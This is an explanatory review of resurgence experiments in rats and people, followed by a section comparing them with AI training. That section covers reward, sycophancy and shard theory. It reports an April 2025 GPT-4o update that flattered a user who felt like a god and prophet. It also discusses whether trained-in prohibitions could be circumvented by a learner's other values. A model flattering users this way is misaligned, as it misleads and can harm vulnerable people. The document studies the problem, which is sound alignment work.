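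Resurgence was worst with leaner reward for requests, although the evidence is very thin. With leaner reward, the old behavior returned 59% less in one child, about twice as much in another, and about two and a half times as much in the third. Mitteer and colleagues acknowledge that a few more children could have changed this result. They found no sign that the usual practice of rewarding every request at first makes the later return worse, and they see no reason to prolong treatment just to prevent resurgence.

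They conclude that momentum theory is "an imperfect framework" for understanding and reducing resurgence, and recommend the temporally weighted matching law instead. Their results on duration give this some support. Going from 4 sessions to 12 should cut the return by about 74% in the momentum example and 52% in the choice example, and the median cut from tripling treatment was 47%. But individual results ranged from 82% less return to 61% more, so results from six children can't distinguish the two models from each other, or either of them from no effect. The results on leaner reward for requests don't favor the choice model, because it also predicts a smaller rise after lean reward than after rich.

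## Whether practice without reward prevents the return

Children whose requests have always worked during treatment can't know whether hitting will work again when requests fail. Longer treatment doesn't teach them this, because the requests keep working. A therapist could instead include periods in which neither behavior works, so that the child learns that hitting still gets nothing when requests fail. Experimenters have tried this with rats, either by gradually reducing the reward for the replacement behavior or by leaving it out of some sessions.

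### Thinning

Winterbauer and Bouton (2012) tested the gradual method in experiments that Trask and colleagues summarize. Rats first learned to press one lever for food. That lever then stopped producing food, and a second lever produced it on VI 20 s. The experimenters added 20 seconds to the schedule in each of the next five sessions, reaching VI 120 s in the last session before the test. When the food stopped, these rats returned to the old lever less than rats that had stayed on VI 20 s. Thinning the schedule worked about equally well whether it changed second by second or in one step halfway through each session.

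However, the rats pressed the old lever somewhat more during the thinning, while the second lever was still producing food. Winterbauer and Bouton called this "early resurgence". They tentatively rejected the idea that some rats had happened to press the old lever just before a pellet arrived and had wrongly connected the two. Both the momentum model and the context account can explain early resurgence, since less food disrupts the old response less and also changes the context.

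Early resurgence makes the benefit of thinning harder to judge. As with constant lean schedules, the rat may already have started pressing the old lever again by the end of Phase 2, so a smaller increase in the test doesn't necessarily mean that it presses that lever less.

The returns that Briggs and Strohmeier counted in the clinic were also early resurgence, because requests were still rewarded part of the time. In rats, larger cuts in the reward for the replacement behavior led to disproportionately larger returns of the old one. Strohmeier and colleagues looked for this exponential pattern in their patients but did not find it with either method of thinning. Some therapists had cut the reward by as much as 89% in a single step. But the therapists who took large steps had first checked how long each patient could cope, which might have hidden the pattern.

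Trask and colleagues cite some evidence from smokers. In a study by Dallery and colleagues (2013), smokers earned vouchers for low carbon monoxide in their breath, daily at first and then twice a week from halfway through treatment. Three months after treatment ended, 18% were abstinent, compared with 7.7% of a control group with matched rewards. At six months the groups no longer differed. Because the study did not compare thinned vouchers with daily ones, it doesn't show whether the thinning helped.

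### Does the order matter?

Bouton and Schepers discovered the effect of the opposite order more or less by accident, in their 2014 experiment on abstinence. They tested whether resurgence would be weaker if rats had to give up the old response to earn food, as patients in contingency management have to give up a drug. Pressing the second lever produced food on VI 10 s, but only after a rat had left the old lever alone for 45 seconds. These rats later returned to the old lever less than rats trained without this rule.

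The abstinence rule turned out not to matter. Each rat in a third group got food for pressing the second lever whenever its match in the abstinence group earned some, whether or not it had been pressing the old lever, and resurgence in this group was about as weak. The two groups got food at similar times. The abstinence rats kept pressing the old lever in the early sessions, so they earned little food then and much more later, the reverse of thinning.

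Schepers's *The Effects of Reinforcer Distribution During Response Elimination on Resurgence* describes experiments, published by Schepers and Bouton in 2015, that compared the two orders directly. Over eight sessions, one group of rats went from VI 10 s to VI 1200 s (about three pellets an hour). Another group went through the same schedules in reverse, so the two groups had the same average reward. A third group stayed on VI 10 s.

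Both orders reduced resurgence compared with constant VI 10 s, but ordinary thinning reduced it more. The rats that had ended on VI 1200 s pressed the old lever less in the test than in the session before. They may have learned very well not to press it, or the old response may have already returned during the thinning and was fading again.

### Alternating sessions

Another of Schepers and Bouton's experiments largely avoids this problem. For one group of rats, the second lever produced food on VI 10 s in odd-numbered sessions and nothing in even-numbered ones. The last session before the test was rewarded, so a lack of food had not already raised the old response. Four of the seven sessions were rewarded, which averages to VI 17.5 s. A second group had VI 17.5 s in every session, and a third had VI 10 s. The old response returned about equally in both of these groups but not in the alternating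 group.

These results are a problem for the momentum model, whose equation has a single term, $R_a$, for the rate at which the replacement earned reinforcers. In the original version, $R_a$ was the rate in the last session of Phase 2. Sweeney and Shahan later suggested using the average over all of Phase 2 when the rate varies a lot. The table compares the predictions of the two versions and the context account.

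| Groups compared | Momentum, final rate | Momentum, average rate | Context account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse thinning and constant VI 10 s | Same | Less after reverse thinning | Less after reverse thinning | Less after reverse thinning |
| Thinning and reverse thinning | Less after thinning | Same | Less after thinning | Less after thinning |
| Alternating and constant VI 10 s | Same | Less after alternating | Less after alternating | Less after alternating |
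| Alternating and constant VI 17.5 s | More after alternating | Same | Less after alternating | Less after alternating |

Using the average for $R_a$ doesn't help much, even where it predicts the right order. With the values from the earlier examples, the old response in the alternating group is predicted to be at 39% of its original rate in the test if $R_a$ is the final rate and 32% if it is the average, but the rats showed no resurgence.

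According to the context account, the alternating rats had learned not to press the old lever when no food came, as in the test. The rats on VI 17.5 s got the same amount of food overall but never had a session without it before the test.

The account is less clear about why ordinary thinning worked better than reverse thinning. Bouton and Trask suggest that the change at the start of the test is less abrupt after a very lean schedule. But the alternating rats didn't return to the old lever, even though they went straight from VI 10 s to nothing, as abrupt a change as for rats with constant VI 10 s. Schepers's conclusion that sessions with little or no reward are especially effective close to the test may explain more. The alternating rats had their last such session two sessions before the test, whereas the rats with reverse thinning had their leanest session eight sessions before it.

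Pigeons with alternating sessions also showed no resurgence in an experiment by Sweeney and Shahan, but neither did pigeons with constant reward on the same VI 60 s schedule. The schedule was probably too lean to produce resurgence, so we can't tell from this experiment whether alternation prevents it in pigeons.

### How much practice is enough?

In the experiments with rats, three cycles of rewarded and unrewarded sessions reduced resurgence substantially, and more cycles added little. But the unrewarded sessions had always been as long as the rewarded ones, which is inconvenient in a clinic, where therapists want to ignore a child's requests for as little time as possible. In *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, published in December 2025, Timothy Shahan and three colleagues tested shorter unrewarded sessions.

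Forty-nine male rats first learned to press a lever for food on VI 10 s. Phase 2 had 13 sessions. In the seven odd-numbered sessions, which lasted half an hour, only pressing a second lever produced food, also on VI 10 s. One group could also earn food this way in the six even-numbered sessions. For the other groups, neither lever produced food in the even-numbered sessions, which lasted 5, 15 or 30 minutes, or lengthened from 5 to 30 minutes in 5-minute steps, depending on the group. Phase 2 ended with a rewarded session, and all the rats then had seven half-hour sessions without food.

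The groups pressed the old lever at similarly low rates in the last session of Phase 2, so any differences in the test were not left over from treatment. The last column of the table gives each group's increase in pressing in the first test session as a percentage of the steady-reward group's increase. The percentages are approximate and come from the test statistics in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*.

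| Unrewarded sessions | Total time unrewarded | Total length of Phase 2 | Increase in old response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 min | 390 min | 100% |
| 5 min | 30 min | 240 min | 54% |
| 15 min | 90 min | 300 min | 26% |
| 5 min growing to 30 min | 105 min | 315 min | 16% |
| 30 min | 180 min | 390 min | 1% |

The rate of pressing in the first test session fell exponentially as the average length of the unrewarded sessions increased, so the first few minutes of practice made the most difference. If the benefit had been proportional to length, the increase would have been about 83% with five-minute sessions and 50% with fifteen-minute ones. Therapists might get much of the benefit from fairly short periods without reward. But the rats with five-minute sessions did not press the old lever significantly less in the test than those with steady reward, so sessions that short may not be reliable.

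Shahan and colleagues describe resurgence as eliminated in both the half-hour group and the group with growing sessions, because neither had a significant increase. This is convincing for the half-hour group, whose increase was almost exactly zero. It is less convincing for the group with growing sessions, which had only nine rats and probably did show a small increase. That group's results also did not differ significantly from those of the fifteen-minute group, which did have a significant increase.

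Starting with short sessions and lengthening them would be practical with children, but it isn't clear that the lengthening itself helped. The growing sessions averaged 17.5 minutes, and resurgence was about as low as the exponential curve predicts for a constant 17.5 minutes. Comparing growing sessions with constant ones of the same average length would settle this.

### What the rats learn

Shahan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the two learned biases in RaC2. In the model, a five-minute session counts the same as a half-hour one, so session length affects the prediction only through $d_m$, the ceiling on those biases. The researchers' straight line gives a $d_m$ of about 4.0 for five-minute sessions and 6.5 for fifteen-minute ones. In the earlier example with five Phase 2 sessions, these values give predicted rates of 15 and 11 old responses a minute in the first test session,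 compared with 17 after steady reward and 8 after half-hour sessions.

Treating every session as one unit may also explain why the model underestimated the rise in old responses during five-minute sessions and overestimated it during half-hour ones. Rats press the old lever most in the first minutes after the food stops. A five-minute session contains only those minutes, so its average rate is high, while a half-hour session also includes a long stretch of little pressing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rats with shorter sessions still tended to press the old lever more when the researchers compared only the first five minutes of every unrewarded session.

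### What the practice costs

Unrewarded sessions might bring back the behavior that the treatment is supposed to stop. In the 2025 experiment, the total number of old responses during Phase 2 did not differ significantly between the groups. The totals for the half-hour group and the steady-reward group can be compared fairly because both groups spent 390 minutes in the chamber. The rats with five-minute sessions spent only 240 minutes there, so a similar total means that they pressed the old lever at a higher average rate.

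The result may also depend on how the rats learned the old response. In earlier experiments with half-hour sessions, rats had pressed the old lever more when the second lever wasn't producing food. Those rats had learned on VI 30 s instead of VI 10 s. The researchers think the richer VI 10 s schedule made the old response fade faster without food, as in Craig and Shahan's 2016 experiment. Children whose problem behavior has worked nearly every time may be more like the rats on VI 10 s, but many parents give in only occasionally.

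The practice also puts the replacement through extinction, which seems strange when a therapist has just taught it. Rats with unrewarded sessions made fewer replacement responses in total, but they quickly learned to press the second lever less when it wasn't producing food and went back to pressing it fast when it was. Shahan and colleagues regard this as desirable, since a child will sometimes have to wait. But a child who has only just learned to ask for things may be slower to try again than a rat, which loses almost nothing by testing a lever.

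On/off training has reduced resurgence in people as well as rats. Smith and Greer (2023), cited by Shahan and colleagues, found that crowdsourced participants made fewer old responses in total during treatment with this training than with steady reward. But clicking a button in an experiment is very different from severe self-injury, and Shahan and colleagues still regard clinical trials of shorter unrewarded sessions as a next step. Until those are done, the evidence that this practice prevents resurgence is strong for rats but only suggestive for patients. A therapist who tries it would do well to start in a clinic, where someone can keep the child safe and nobody will reward the hitting.

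### Teaching several replacements

Clinicians can also prepare a child for a request that fails by teaching more than one way to ask. If handing over a picture card doesn't work, the child could press a button that speaks instead of hitting someone. Clinicians often teach the requests one after another and stop granting each one when they introduce the next, so the child also gets some practice with requests that no longer work.

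The early results were mixed. *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* describes a study of three adults with developmental disabilities in which teaching several responses reduced resurgence. In a follow-up with two people with problem behavior, the effect varied. In another study, having extra responses available reduced resurgence even though nobody had taught or rewarded them. Those responses were clicks on circles on a screen that looked much like the original circle, so the participants may just have spread their clicks over more circles.

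The 2025 study had eight participants in four pairs. One member of each pair learned three ways of asking, such as handing over a card, touching a card or pressing a button, and the other learned one. The researchers gave both members of each pair nearly the same number of rewards, then ran three sessions without rewards. The table shows the average responses per minute in those sessions.

| Pair | Old response, three requests taught | Old response, one request taught | Requests, three taught | Requests, one taught |
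|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 1.47 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 3.80 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The old behavior returned in three of the four participants who had learned three requests and in two of the four who had learned one. The researchers conclude that teaching several requests doesn't reliably prevent resurgence but may help people keep asking. Their evidence for the second point comes from the first session, when in two of the four pairs, requests made up a larger share of responding for the participant with three requests. But over all the sessions, the participant with one request asked more often in three of the pairs. Broken equipment also affected the results. One participant lost one of three ways of asking after the first session, and another lost their only way of asking, so the table gives that person's figure for the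 first session alone.

*Examining resurgence in rats following expanded‐operant treatments* (Nist and Shahan, 2023) provided a better-controlled test. It compared one replacement behavior with five, made available either together or one after another, at similar overall rates of reward. In two experiments, neither arrangement with five replacements reduced resurgence.

According to the choice model, five replacements that share the reward one would have earned have about the same combined value as that one, so the old response should increase just as much when that value falls. The context account can also explain the result. Rats trained on five replacements in sequence learn that one can stop working while another starts, but before the test they never experience a time when none of them works.

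## Penalties and replacements compared in animals and people

When experimenters stop rewarding an old response, the only drawback to making it is the lost reward and a little wasted effort. Parents, employers and courts more often try to stop a behavior by adding an unwanted consequence. Psychologists call this punishment, and a penalty is any consequence that makes a behavior less frequent. In experiments with rats, the penalty is usually a brief shock to the feet. According to *Resurgence of Two-Response Sequences Punished by Point-Loss Response Cost in Humans* (Okouchi, 2015), clinicians almost never use shock with people, and are more likely to use mild reprimands, time-outs or the loss of something the person has earned.

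Penalties tend to work quickly, but it is harder to find out whether their effects last, partly because people combine them with rewards in different ways. If a child hits people to get attention, for example, adults could try any of these:

- Penalty alone: hitting costs the child screen time, and nobody teaches another way to get attention.
- Penalty plus replacement: hitting costs screen time, and asking for attention works.
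- Reward for abstaining: asking works only if the child hasn't hit anyone for a while.
- Outcompeting: hitting still gets attention, but not hitting gets the child something better.

### Penalty alone

Bouton and Schepers (2015) trained rats to press a lever for food in one box. In a second box, pressing still earned food but sometimes also brought a brief shock, and the rats soon pressed much less. They pressed more again when they were returned to the first box or moved to a third, neutral one. Punished behavior therefore shows renewal, as extinguished behavior does.

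Bouton's laboratory later compared punishment and extinction directly. Rats earned food by pressing in one box for six sessions, then had four sessions in another. There, 12 rats still earned food, but their presses also produced a half-second shock about every 90 seconds. Eight others no longer got food for pressing. Another 12 kept earning food and got shocks at the same moments as the punished rats, regardless of what they were doing. By the fourth session, this last group was pressing about as fast as before the shocks began, so the punished rats weren't just afraid of the box. Back in the original box, with no food or shocks, the punished and extinguished rats resumed pressing about equally. In a separate experiment, punished and extinguished rats also resumed pressing about equally after a week in their home cages.

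The two methods differed when pressing began to earn food again and no longer brought shocks. The extinguished rats took up pressing faster than when they first learned it, but the punished rats took about as long as they had the first time. Bouton's group thinks the punished rats were slower because they had learned to hold back while food was available, whereas the extinguished rats had learned to hold back only while it wasn't. Another possibility is that the punished rats pressed so rarely that they were slow to find out the shocks had stopped. In either case, the slower return is an advantage of penalties, since bad habits often start being rewarded again. But this result comes from one experiment with 15 rats, and the penalty didn't prevent pressing from returning.

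### Adding a penalty to a replacement

Okouchi describes two rat experiments that added shocks to Phase 2 of the usual procedure. Rawson and Leitenberg (1973) gave a weak shock of 0.25 milliamperes (mA) for each press on the old lever. Over 15 test sessions without food or shocks, these rats returned to the lever as much as rats that had never been shocked. Kestner and colleagues (2015) used a stronger shock, 0.6 mA, and the old response increased in only one of five rats, compared with four of five that received no shocks. The difference is large, but with so few rats, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

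Okouchi ran a version with 24 students, who touched white squares on a screen. For half of them, touching two particular squares in order first earned 100 points (worth five yen) on a VI 10 s schedule. That sequence then stopped earning points, and a different sequence earned them on VI 2 s. Some students also lost 100 points every time they made the old sequence. These fines made them give it up faster. But when neither sequence earned or lost points, they went back to the old one about as much as the students who had not been fined.

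The other 12 students had never earned points for the first sequence. Nearly all of them also tried it during the test, but much less often than the students who had earned points with it. This difference is better evidence of resurgence in human adults than the earlier laboratory tasks, in which the old response increased no more than a control. The evidence about fines is weaker, because each group had only six students and some of those who could lose points did so only once.

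In *A parametric manipulation and meta-analysis of target-response punishment on resurgence*, Martinez-Perez, Ritchey and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger penalties reduce resurgence more, using people recruited online. The old response had earned 100 points at a time, and during treatment each one cost 1, 100, 320 or 1,000 points, depending on the group. Larger fines reduced the old response more while they were in force, but had no effect on how much it returned once responses no longer earned or lost points. Martinez-Perez and colleagues also combined their results with earlier experiments on several species and kinds of penalty, and found that penalties had no systematic effect on resurgence.

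One possible reason is that people who have stopped making the old response no longer lose points for it. By the end of treatment, someone facing a 1,000-point penalty and someone facing none may be behaving almost identically, earning points with the replacement. The replacement then stops earning points for both of them.

Individual experiments could still differ from the average. In zebrafish, for example, adding a shock to extinction did reduce resurgence. But *Effects of punishing target response during extinction on resurgence and renewal* also reports that the shocked fish showed more renewal when they returned to the surroundings where they had learned the response. The renewal result is hard to interpret because the groups were already responding at different rates before the test. If it is right, a penalty could make relapse less likely when the replacement is no longer reinforced,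 but more likely on a return to the original surroundings.

### When the old response still earns its reward

In all these experiments with a replacement, the experimenters had also stopped rewarding the old response. That isn't always possible outside a laboratory. A teacher who wants a student to stop interrupting, for example, can't prevent the other students from laughing.

*Resurgence of a Target Behavior Suppressed by a Combination of Punishment* (2019), from Shahan's laboratory, describes an experiment with rats. Throughout Phase 2, pressing a lever still produced food but also a mild shock, and the rats could also get food by poking their noses into a hole. When the food and shocks all stopped, the rats went back to pressing the lever. A second group, which had the same penalty but no replacement, did not press more when the food and shocks stopped. Nall and Shahan (2019), in *Resurgence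 of punishment-suppressed cocaine seeking in rats*, report resurgence with cocaine in place of food.

So ending the penalty was not enough to bring the old response back. It returned only in rats that had been given a replacement and then lost it. The experiment doesn't show that a penalty works better without a replacement, for two reasons.

First, the rats that received only a penalty stopped getting food when the shocks stopped, so they had no reason to resume pressing. By contrast, a student who stops getting detentions for interrupting still gets laughs. The rats in Bouton's laboratory that could earn food again after the shocks ended resumed pressing.

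Second, a rat with no other source of food has more reason to put up with the shocks and keep pressing. If it is still pressing fairly often at the end of treatment, a further increase is less likely. *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* supports this point by showing that rats were better at holding back from occasionally penalized cocaine when they could also earn sucrose. A replacement thus seems to make a penalty more effective while both last, but it also adds a source of reinforcement that the learner can later lose.

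### Penalizing the replacement

Penalizing a replacement response can also bring the old response back. *Efeitos da punição de uma resposta alternativa na ressurgência de uma resposta* (Azevedo, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of Brasília, reports three experiments in which rats went through the usual first two phases. In the test, the replacement still earned food but now also brought a penalty, and the old response still earned nothing.

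| Penalty for the replacement | Rats that returned to the old response |
|---|---|
| Shocks at a constant 0.6 mA | 3 of 6 |
| Shocks rising from 0.25 to 0.75 mA over several days | 6 of 6 |
| Time-outs rising from 5 to 50 seconds | 1 of 6 |

Azevedo repeated the whole procedure with rising shocks twice more, and all six rats returned to the old response each time. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018), in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence of a previously extinguished target*, also report the effect. (Fontes and Azevedo are the same person.)

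The choice model can explain this fairly easily, because a shock lowers the value of the replacement relative to the old response. Bouton's context account explains it less easily, because the food that signaled "don't press the old lever" was still available. The shocks could have changed the context, but then it is unclear why time-outs of up to 50 seconds, which a rat would surely notice, had so little effect. The shocks may also have worked indirectly. A rat that makes the replacement response less often because of the shocks will also earn less food, and a cut in food can bring back the old response by itself.

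For a child in treatment, the equivalent would be a parent who grants every request but complains about it. The complaints might make hitting more likely. However, time-outs are closer than shocks to what parents use, and they brought the old response back in only one rat.

### Paying only for abstinence

The abstinence rule in Bouton and Schepers's 2014 experiments was a mild penalty, since each press on the old lever took away some of the time a rat had to earn food.

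The first experiment had 32 female rats and eight treatment sessions. One group of eight could collect food from the second lever no matter how recently they had pressed the old one. The other three groups could collect it only if they had not pressed the old lever for at least 15 seconds in the first four sessions, and for at least 45, 90 or 135 seconds, depending on the group, in the last four. On a variable-interval 10-second (VI 10 s) schedule, which makes food available every 10 seconds on average, a rat misses about four pellets during a 45-second delay.

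During the first two sessions, rats under the rule pressed the old lever more than rats without it, probably because they took longer to discover that pressing the second lever produced pellets. Two of them barely learned this and earned only 7 and 14 pellets in the whole phase, while others under the same rules averaged around 800. Bouton and Schepers left these two out of the analysis, but a treatment program couldn't leave out patients who never manage the first period of abstinence and so never get the reward for it.

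The rule weakened the later return to the old lever but didn't prevent it, and raising the required abstinence from 45 to 135 seconds made no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, this benefit seemed to come from the timing of the food, because partner rats that got food at about the same times without having to abstain returned to the old lever just as little.

During the last two treatment sessions, the rats under the rule pressed the old lever significantly less than the rats on ordinary VI 10 s, but their partners did not. The rule therefore seems to have slightly improved suppression while it was in force, but not afterwards.

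With only 12 rats under the rule and 12 partners, a small lasting effect could have gone undetected. The context account also may not correctly explain why the timing of the food mattered. The rats under the rule and their partners also made more unrewarded presses early in treatment, so Leitenberg's response prevention account predicts the same result. In the first experiment, the rats with the 135-second rule earned less food than those with the 45-second rule but returned to the old lever just as much, which is hard to explain with any theory that relies on the rate of food.

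The experiment also shows how a reduction in resurgence can be wrongly attributed to a penalty. Penalties usually change how much reward a learner gets, and getting less reward can reduce resurgence even without a penalty. A researcher who compares penalized and unpenalized learners without matching their rewards can't tell whether the penalty or the change in reward caused the difference.

### Outcompeting a drug

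In the abstinence experiments, the old lever no longer produced food, so the rats would eventually have stopped pressing it even without any rule. A person who is trying to stop drinking, by contrast, can still get a drink at any time.

Craig, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Resurgence of ethanol seeking following voluntary abstinence produced by nondrug differential reinforcement*, brought the laboratory procedure closer to this situation. Their rats pressed a lever for alcohol, and the lever kept producing alcohol during treatment. But the rats could also earn food by not pressing for a set period, and each press restarted that period. They almost stopped pressing. When the researchers then withheld both the food and the alcohol, pressing increased.

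Resurgence therefore occurred even though the rats had in a sense chosen to abstain. However, ending the food removed both the reward for abstaining and the penalty for pressing, since there was no longer a pellet to delay. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

Shahan's choice model needs some adjustment before it can describe these rats, because a rat that isn't pressing earns no alcohol. Modelers must decide whether to treat sessions without pressing like extinction or to assume the rat still knows that alcohol is available.

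In the earlier example with three sessions of reward for each response, the old response had a 32% share of the total value at the start of Phase 3. This rises to 60% if the rat counts the alcohol it could have had during treatment. But on that assumption the old response would already have a 57% share at the end of treatment, when the real rats were hardly pressing. Modelers could remove this mismatch by assuming that the food is worth many times as much as the alcohol, or by including the fact that pressing delays the food. Craig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Abstinence as Choice*, explored ways to model the results and concluded that the data may not be enough to choose between them.

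Other experiments make animals choose between a drug and tasty food on each trial. Animals often return to drug seeking when the food is no longer available, and *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* notes that they sought methamphetamine more after 21 days of abstaining in favor of food than after one day. But both the momentum and choice models would normally predict less resurgence after longer treatment, so time spent abstaining may not be enough to protect someone if the drug never stops working.

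### Vouchers

Contingency management, the voucher treatment for drug users, combines several of these methods. The voucher is a competing reward, the patient has to abstain to get it, and there is usually a penalty for drug use. Trask and colleagues explain that the value of the voucher typically rises with each drug-free sample and often drops back to its starting level after a positive one. If the voucher starts at $5 and rises by $1 each time, a patient who uses the drug after ten clean samples loses a $15 voucher and starts again at $5. If the next ten samples are clean, that one use will have cost the patient $125 in total.

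The abstinence experiments give a reason to doubt that requiring patients to abstain will protect them after the vouchers end. They do not show that the requirement is pointless. The rats' old lever had stopped working, so they had little reason to keep pressing it, with or without the rule. A drug user's drug still works, so vouchers that arrived regardless of the test results might not produce any abstinence at all.

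Bouton and Schepers describe contingency management as effective against several drugs, but they say the evidence is more mixed on whether people stay abstinent after the vouchers stop. This is consistent with Dallery's study, in which the smokers' advantage had disappeared six months after treatment.

None of these experiments tested all four methods on the same learners, and most followed them for only a few sessions after treatment. On the evidence so far, penalties make an old behavior fade faster but do not reliably delay its return when the replacement is no longer rewarded. Their one clear advantage, in a single experiment with rats, was slower relearning when the old behavior was rewarded again. There is no good evidence that a replacement prevents the old behavior's return better than penalties do once the replacement's reward has ended, and in Shahan's laboratory losing the replacement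 brought the old response back.

A treatment could instead avoid ending the reward. Trask and colleagues describe a program called the therapeutic workplace, in which people can work a full day at a paid data-entry job each day they test negative for drugs. The job also teaches a skill they may be able to use elsewhere. If the job can continue indefinitely, the patients never go through the equivalent of Phase 3.

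## Whether the comparison with AI training holds

Most AI systems never go through the equivalent of Phase 3 either, but for a different reason. Their developers reward some behaviors during training and discourage others, then usually stop training, so nothing the finished system does earns or loses reward. A rat in that position would be in Phase 3, the test phase of a resurgence experiment, but it would go on learning after its food stopped, and most AI systems don't learn after training ends.

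### How reward changes an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text one short piece at a time. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how likely each possible next piece is. These probabilities are the model's policy. Even a simple system has a policy if it chooses among actions or outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error when to turn on the heater.

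Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, which changes its weights. In some fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that people have chosen. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own outputs, and each output gets a reward, which is just a number. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether mathematics or code is right.

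Lambert gives the basic rule behind policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for language models:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in them.
- $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model produces output $a$ in response to prompt $s$.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely.
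- $\Psi$ is a score for the output.

A positive score makes the output more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing. Developers usually calculate the score by subtracting a baseline from the reward, often the average reward of the model's other answers to the same prompt. If those average 0.6, an answer with a reward of 0.4 scores −0.2 and becomes less likely, so a below-average reward works as a penalty.

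Too much of this training can ruin a model. Lambert mentions models that began repeating text, switching languages or producing neat reasoning with absurd answers. To prevent this, developers often keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, usually from just before reinforcement learning. They reduce the reward as the trained model's probabilities move away from the copy's.

### The three phases in a language model

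Flattery fits the comparison fairly well. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that when a user reported feeling like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert explains that training can reinforce such answers if the people who compare answers rate supportive ones too highly. Developers might then reward polite disagreement instead.

| Phase | Rat | Language model |
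|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressing a lever earns food | Earlier training makes flattery likely |
| 2 | Pressing earns nothing, and pulling a chain earns food | Fine-tuning rewards polite disagreement and not flattery |
| 3 | Neither earns anything | People use the model with fixed weights, or further training rewards neither |

The comparison is loose even in the first two phases. Many of a model's faults come from the text it learned to predict, not from reward, so $r$, the rate of Phase 1 reinforcement in the momentum equation, has no obvious value. In Phase 2, the difference between extinction and a penalty largely disappears. If polite disagreement gets a reward of 1 and flattery gets 0, the baseline is somewhere in between, so flattery receives a negative score even though nobody set out to penalize it.

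Phase 3 differs most from AI training. A rat's pressing returns and then fades as the rat learns that pressing still earns nothing. A model with fixed weights can't learn this, so if a new situation brings its flattery back, the flattery won't fade with repetition.

The end of reward also cannot bring the flattery back by itself. Bouton's rats ate the pellets, so they could notice when the pellets stopped. A language model's reward is normally not part of its input, so the input is the same whether or not anyone is calculating a reward. But if developers rewarded polite disagreement only in answers to short test questions, a long emotional conversation might be different enough for flattery to return. In an animal, a return caused by a change of context would be called renewal, not resurgence.

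A closer counterpart to Phase 3 might be a failure that the model can detect in its input. For example, an AI agent that has learned a new way to edit files might go back to an older way after several error messages. Its weights haven't changed, and any reward is irrelevant, because the agent is responding to the error messages in its input.

### An animal trainer's warning

foodforthought, a neuroscientist with twenty years of experience training rats and mice, thinks AI developers could learn from animal trainers. At the suggestion of the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, foodforthought compared the two kinds of training in *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, posted on the forum LessWrong on December 17, 2025.

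The post describes the gradual loss of learned behavior after training ends as one of the biggest problems in animal training. A puppy that has learned not to jump on people eventually goes back to jumping if nobody at home enforces the rule. A single large reward for the wrong behavior can be worse. If a dog that has learned not to steal food finds the Thanksgiving turkey unguarded, eating it may undo years of training.

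These examples illustrate two different problems. Getting the turkey rewards stealing again, just as a tired parent who gives in rewards a child's hitting. The puppy's case is closer to resurgence, although foodforthought doesn't say whether the puppy was ever rewarded for a replacement behavior, such as sitting to greet visitors.

foodforthought originally assumed that language models keep changing their weights in response to each user's feedback. Readers pointed out that this was not common, and foodforthought edited the post to say that weights are generally fixed once a model is in use. The warning about extinction now applies only if users can fine-tune their own copies. One reader did agree that a model's persona could change within a single conversation, but that doesn't require any change in the weights.

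For models that do keep learning, foodforthought suggests occasional feedback after release, perhaps from a built-in teacher that users can't alter. Another suggestion is to make each adjustable weight the sum of three parts: its value at release, a quick adjustment to the user that soon fades, and a slow adjustment that fades over a very long time. If a user stopped pushing such a model toward bad behavior, it would drift back to its behavior at release, so the return of an old behavior would be a safety feature.

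### Positive values and prohibitions

Turner argued in 2022 that a value such as protecting people is likely to last longer than a prohibition on killing them. The argument comes from shard theory, the view that training builds many separate influences on a learner's decisions. These influences, called shards, are each active in particular situations.

Turner's example is a baby who learns to drink juice in front of them. Later, the baby turns around, sees juice and drinks it, which reinforces turning around. The baby then learns to cross the room for juice, and eventually to plan for it. Each step leads to a situation where an earlier lesson applies, so the value the baby places on juice spreads into more of their behavior.

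A prohibition on killing gives training less to reinforce, because success means that something doesn't happen. Turner expects the prohibition to stay primitive while the learner's other values become more sophisticated, until those values can produce plans that get around it. Turner therefore advises training an AI system to want to protect or help people. These are guesses and intuitions, not experimental results.

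The difference may be smaller than the example suggests. A positive value can also stop developing, for instance in someone who always carries juice and never needs to look for it. A learner given a prohibition might learn to recognize dangerous situations early and avoid them.

Turner's argument for shard theory is also about what grows while training continues, whereas the animals' replacement behaviors failed after reinforcement had ended. Pulling a chain for pellets is a positive behavior, but it still failed once the pellets stopped. And in the standard setup that Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one answer, so a chain of behaviors like the baby's would have to form within a single answer. Such a chain has more room to form in agents that work through long tasks.

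### Selection or incentive?

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* objects to the usual comparison of AI training with dog training. A dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting produces them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never receives a reward. It acts, a separate function scores the action, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely.

The post instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. On this view, reward selects behavior rather than acting as an incentive, so we shouldn't assume that a trained model wants reward or will notice when it ends.

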